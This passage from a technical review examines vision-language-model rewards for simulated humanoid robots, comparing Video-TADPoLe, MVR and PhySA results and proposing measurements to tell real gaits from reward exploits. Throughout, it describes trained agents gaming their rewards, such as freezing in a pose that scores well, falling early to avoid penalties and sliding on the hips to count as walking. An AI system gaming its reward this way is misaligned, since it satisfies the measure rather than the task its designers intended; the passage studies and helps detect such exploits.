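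It is too early to credit the generator itself, though, because Video-TADPoLe also benefited from tuning. The team tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames and reported the best for each task, while ViCLIP-RM always used eight. They also chose the weights of the two reward terms by how well the Humanoid stood and walked. In a three-run test, the chosen weights gave a walking reward of 226, while four other settings gave between 3 and 152. The lowest value came from the setting with the most weight on the naturalness term, so that term can't teach walking by itself.

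The best comparison for this question would be between one-frame and four-frame windows in Video-TADPoLe. The team tried a one-frame window in its search but reported only the best-performing settings. It does mention that agents did worse with windows of eight or more frames. Those agents learned a coherent movement and repeated it, but their poses fitted the prompt less well. This could be a mild motion exploit, in which the movement earns the reward and the posture no longer matters much.

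Single-frame results give better evidence on the effect of using a generative model. In MetaWorld, the team added either CLIP's score or TADPoLe's to a signal for true success. Over twelve tasks, agents succeeded 42% of the time with TADPoLe and about 21% with CLIP, so the generative model did better than CLIP even without video clips. But agents that received only the success signal did better than both, at 51%. On closing a window, they succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 30% when TADPoLe's score was added and 0% when CLIP's was. Adding a frame scorer can evidently prevent an agent from learning a task that it would otherwise learn.

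### One rating from four cameras

MVR (Luo et al., March 2026) illustrates its argument against image scores with a humanoid that keeps returning to the one pose that best matches "running". The paper doesn't measure how often a trained agent does this.

Their alternative uses four cameras placed around the robot at 90-degree intervals. The program renders one episode in nine, each time from a randomly chosen camera, and ViCLIP scores the video. A second model then learns to rate single states of the robot by comparing clips in pairs. Let two clips have the scores $\psi$ and $\psi'$. The probability that the first is better is then

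$$\sigma(\psi - \psi')$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the probability is about 0.62. The second model must give the states in each clip ratings whose averages lead to the same probability. A further loss makes two sequences of states as similar to each other as ViCLIP's embeddings of their videos are.

The cameras matter because the second model doesn't take images as input. A movement gives it the same input from every side, so its rating ends up near the average of the scores from all the cameras. If a pose scores 0.9 from one camera and 0.3 from the other three, its rating will be about 0.45, lower than that of a movement that scores 0.6 from all four. This should make it harder to get a high rating by lining things up for one camera, as happened with the gripper in the Stanford project. It doesn't help against a robot frozen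 in mid-stride, which looks like a runner from every side.

### What MVR achieved

Luo and colleagues tested nine simulated humanoid tasks from the HumanoidBench benchmark. Walking means moving forward at about 1 metre per second, and running means 5. The next table shows returns out of a possible 1,000, averaged over three runs. Every agent received the simulator's task reward, with a visual reward added to it in the last three columns.

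| Task | Task reward only | With VLM-RM (images) | With RoboCLIP (clips) | With MVR (clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 927 ± 2 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 749 ± 57 |
| Stairs | 283 ± 121 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 209 ± 166 |
| Slopes | 515 ± 106 | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 735 ± 143 |
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 919 ± 29 |
| Balance on a board | 257 ± 54 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 300 ± 58 |

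The image rewards ruined running and helped with standing and balancing, which fits the argument about poses. Other results fit it less well. VLM-RM did not harm walking, and on two sitting tasks, where a held pose is correct, it did worse than the task reward alone. We can conclude only that the robot failed to run from a return of 15, since it may have frozen in a running pose or fallen over almost immediately.

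VLM-RM and MVR differ in more than the number of frames, so Luo and colleagues also ran MVR with CLIP's image scores in place of ViCLIP's clip scores. Performance dropped, which is better evidence that the clips themselves help. But the clip scores could help without containing any information about frame order, because the rating model averages over the states in a clip. Replacing the plain average with attention, which weights some states more than others, raised the standing score slightly from 919 to 941 but lowered the running score from 749 to 520. The attention network processed each state separately, so it couldn't use frame order either.

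MVR's lead on running is less certain than it looks in the table. In an appendix that compares MVR with RoboCLIP's original code, MVR averages 581 on the same task, below the 648 for the task reward alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With SAC, another learning algorithm, MVR also did slightly worse than the task reward, at 280 against 299.

Running also worked best when the visual reward had the smallest of three weights, 0.01. At that weight, the visual reward can vary by only about 0.02 per step, while the task reward can reach about 1. The visual reward may still guide the agent towards a better gait early in training. But the agent would gain almost nothing by exploiting it, so the agent's good behaviour is only weak evidence that the clip score can't be exploited.

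More cameras helped on average. Going from one camera to four raised the returns by nearly 100 points on running, slopes and the harder of the two sitting tasks. The best camera depended on the task, though:

| Camera | Run | Hard sitting task |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 611 | 528 |
| 90° | 651 | 659 |
| 180° | 875 | 452 |
| 270° | 568 | 724 |
| Random choice among the four | 749 | 757 |

Using the 180° camera alone worked better for running than choosing a view at random, but random choice doesn't require knowing the best camera in advance. Showing ViCLIP all four views together worked worse than picking one at random, with 673 on running and 511 on sitting. Luo and colleagues suspect that joining the views disrupts the continuity of the movement.

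In the sitting task, a visual reward also corrected a weakness in the hand-written one. Robots earned a high task reward for leaning on the chair, perching on its edge or sitting on its leg, because they were close to the chair. MVR rated these states lower. The simulator's reward can have static exploits too, so it isn't a perfect measure of success even when it is used as the true reward.

### Does the visual reward really fade?

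MVR's visual reward is the average of $\log \sigma(f(s) - f(s'))$, where $f$ rates the robot's current state $s$ and states $s'$ from its best clips so far. If the two ratings are equal, the formula gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about −0.69, although Luo and colleagues write that the reward approaches zero once the robot behaves like those clips. Since the ratings lie between −1 and 1, the reward lies between −2.13 and −0.13.

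The benefit of improving further does shrink as the robot improves. The slope of the curve is 0.88 when the robot's state rates 2 points below the reference, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.12 when it rates 2 points above. So when the robot has caught up with its best clips, the visual reward still provides at least half of its maximum incentive to improve.

On the harder sitting task, the team found that the visual reward at the end of successful episodes had shrunk to about 23% of its early size. But that task ends in a held pose. A runner keeps passing through better and worse states, so its visual reward might not shrink as much.

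When a reward is always negative, a robot can also avoid further penalties by falling early, because many locomotion simulators end the episode when it falls. This might explain why agents trained on MVR's visual reward alone earned less than 8 points on each of four tasks, including standing. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility or describe what the agents did.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *PhySA*, where they turned GPT-4o's ratings of short clips of a simulated humanoid into a reward. In an early trial, the ratings were close to zero while the robot was still falling over, and the policy learned to sit. A rating of zero subtracted 0.4 from the reward at every step, whatever the robot did, which reduced the benefit of staying upright. The team then gave the ratings less weight while episodes were short.

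### Telling a gait from an exploit

We can't identify an exploit in a walking robot just by noticing that its motion repeats. Simple measurements can help, but each one misses something. The table gives the expected readings.

| Behaviour | Distance covered | Foot contacts | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Grows steadily | Left and right alternate | Moderate |
| Frozen in mid-stride | None | Don't change | Low |
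| Marching on the spot | None | Left and right alternate | Moderate |
| Shaking the limbs | Little or none | Irregular | High |
| Sliding on the hips | Grows steadily | Almost none | Varies |

The last row comes from a real case. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Batra and colleagues in which a simulated humanoid no longer had to stay above a minimum height. It fell over at once and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground. This would count as walking if only distance were measured, and so would marching on the spot if only foot contacts were. The humanoid's reward didn't come from a vision model, but the same measurements could also mistakenly count a robot scored on video clips as walking.

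Energy use is worth recording because vision-language models may favour wild movement. Fu and colleagues had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how good the movement looked in clips of humanoids. All four gave higher ratings to clips with more joint acceleration, a measure of jerkiness, with an average correlation of 0.66. But the models might be less biased if the prompt asked only whether the robot was walking.

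Training on GPT-4o's ratings without the team's smoothness correction raised joint acceleration by 136%. This probably isn't a straightforward motion exploit, because GPT-4o rated the robot only every 200,000 steps and the program added the same amount to the reward at every step in between. A rating of 6 added 0.05 whether the robot was striding or stumbling, so the agent got no immediate reward for jerking its limbs. Joint acceleration is also hard to compare between simulators, since making the physics calculation coarser raised it nearly fivefold.

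Human ratings catch odd postures that the other measures miss, and they work best if the raters don't know which method produced each video. When raters in the TADPoLe study chose which of two videos looked more natural, 84% preferred Video-TADPoLe's Humanoid to ViCLIP-RM's and 76% preferred its Dog. About a quarter chose ViCLIP-RM's Dog, which had stopped moving. A still dog can look natural, so raters should also be asked separately whether it is walking. The camera should show some fixed scenery so that raters can tell walking from marching on the spot.

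The simulator's walking task requires forward speed, so MVR's best walkers could hardly have earned 927 out of 1,000 by marching on the spot. Their repetitive motion is part of the task. Video-TADPoLe's Dog took steps but earned only a fifth of the reward that a properly trained dog did, and the distance it covered would be much more informative than its published score.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe an agent scored on video clips that moves its limbs without travelling. Papers in this area rarely report distance or foot contacts alongside the learned score, so such an agent could easily appear in a table only as a low return.
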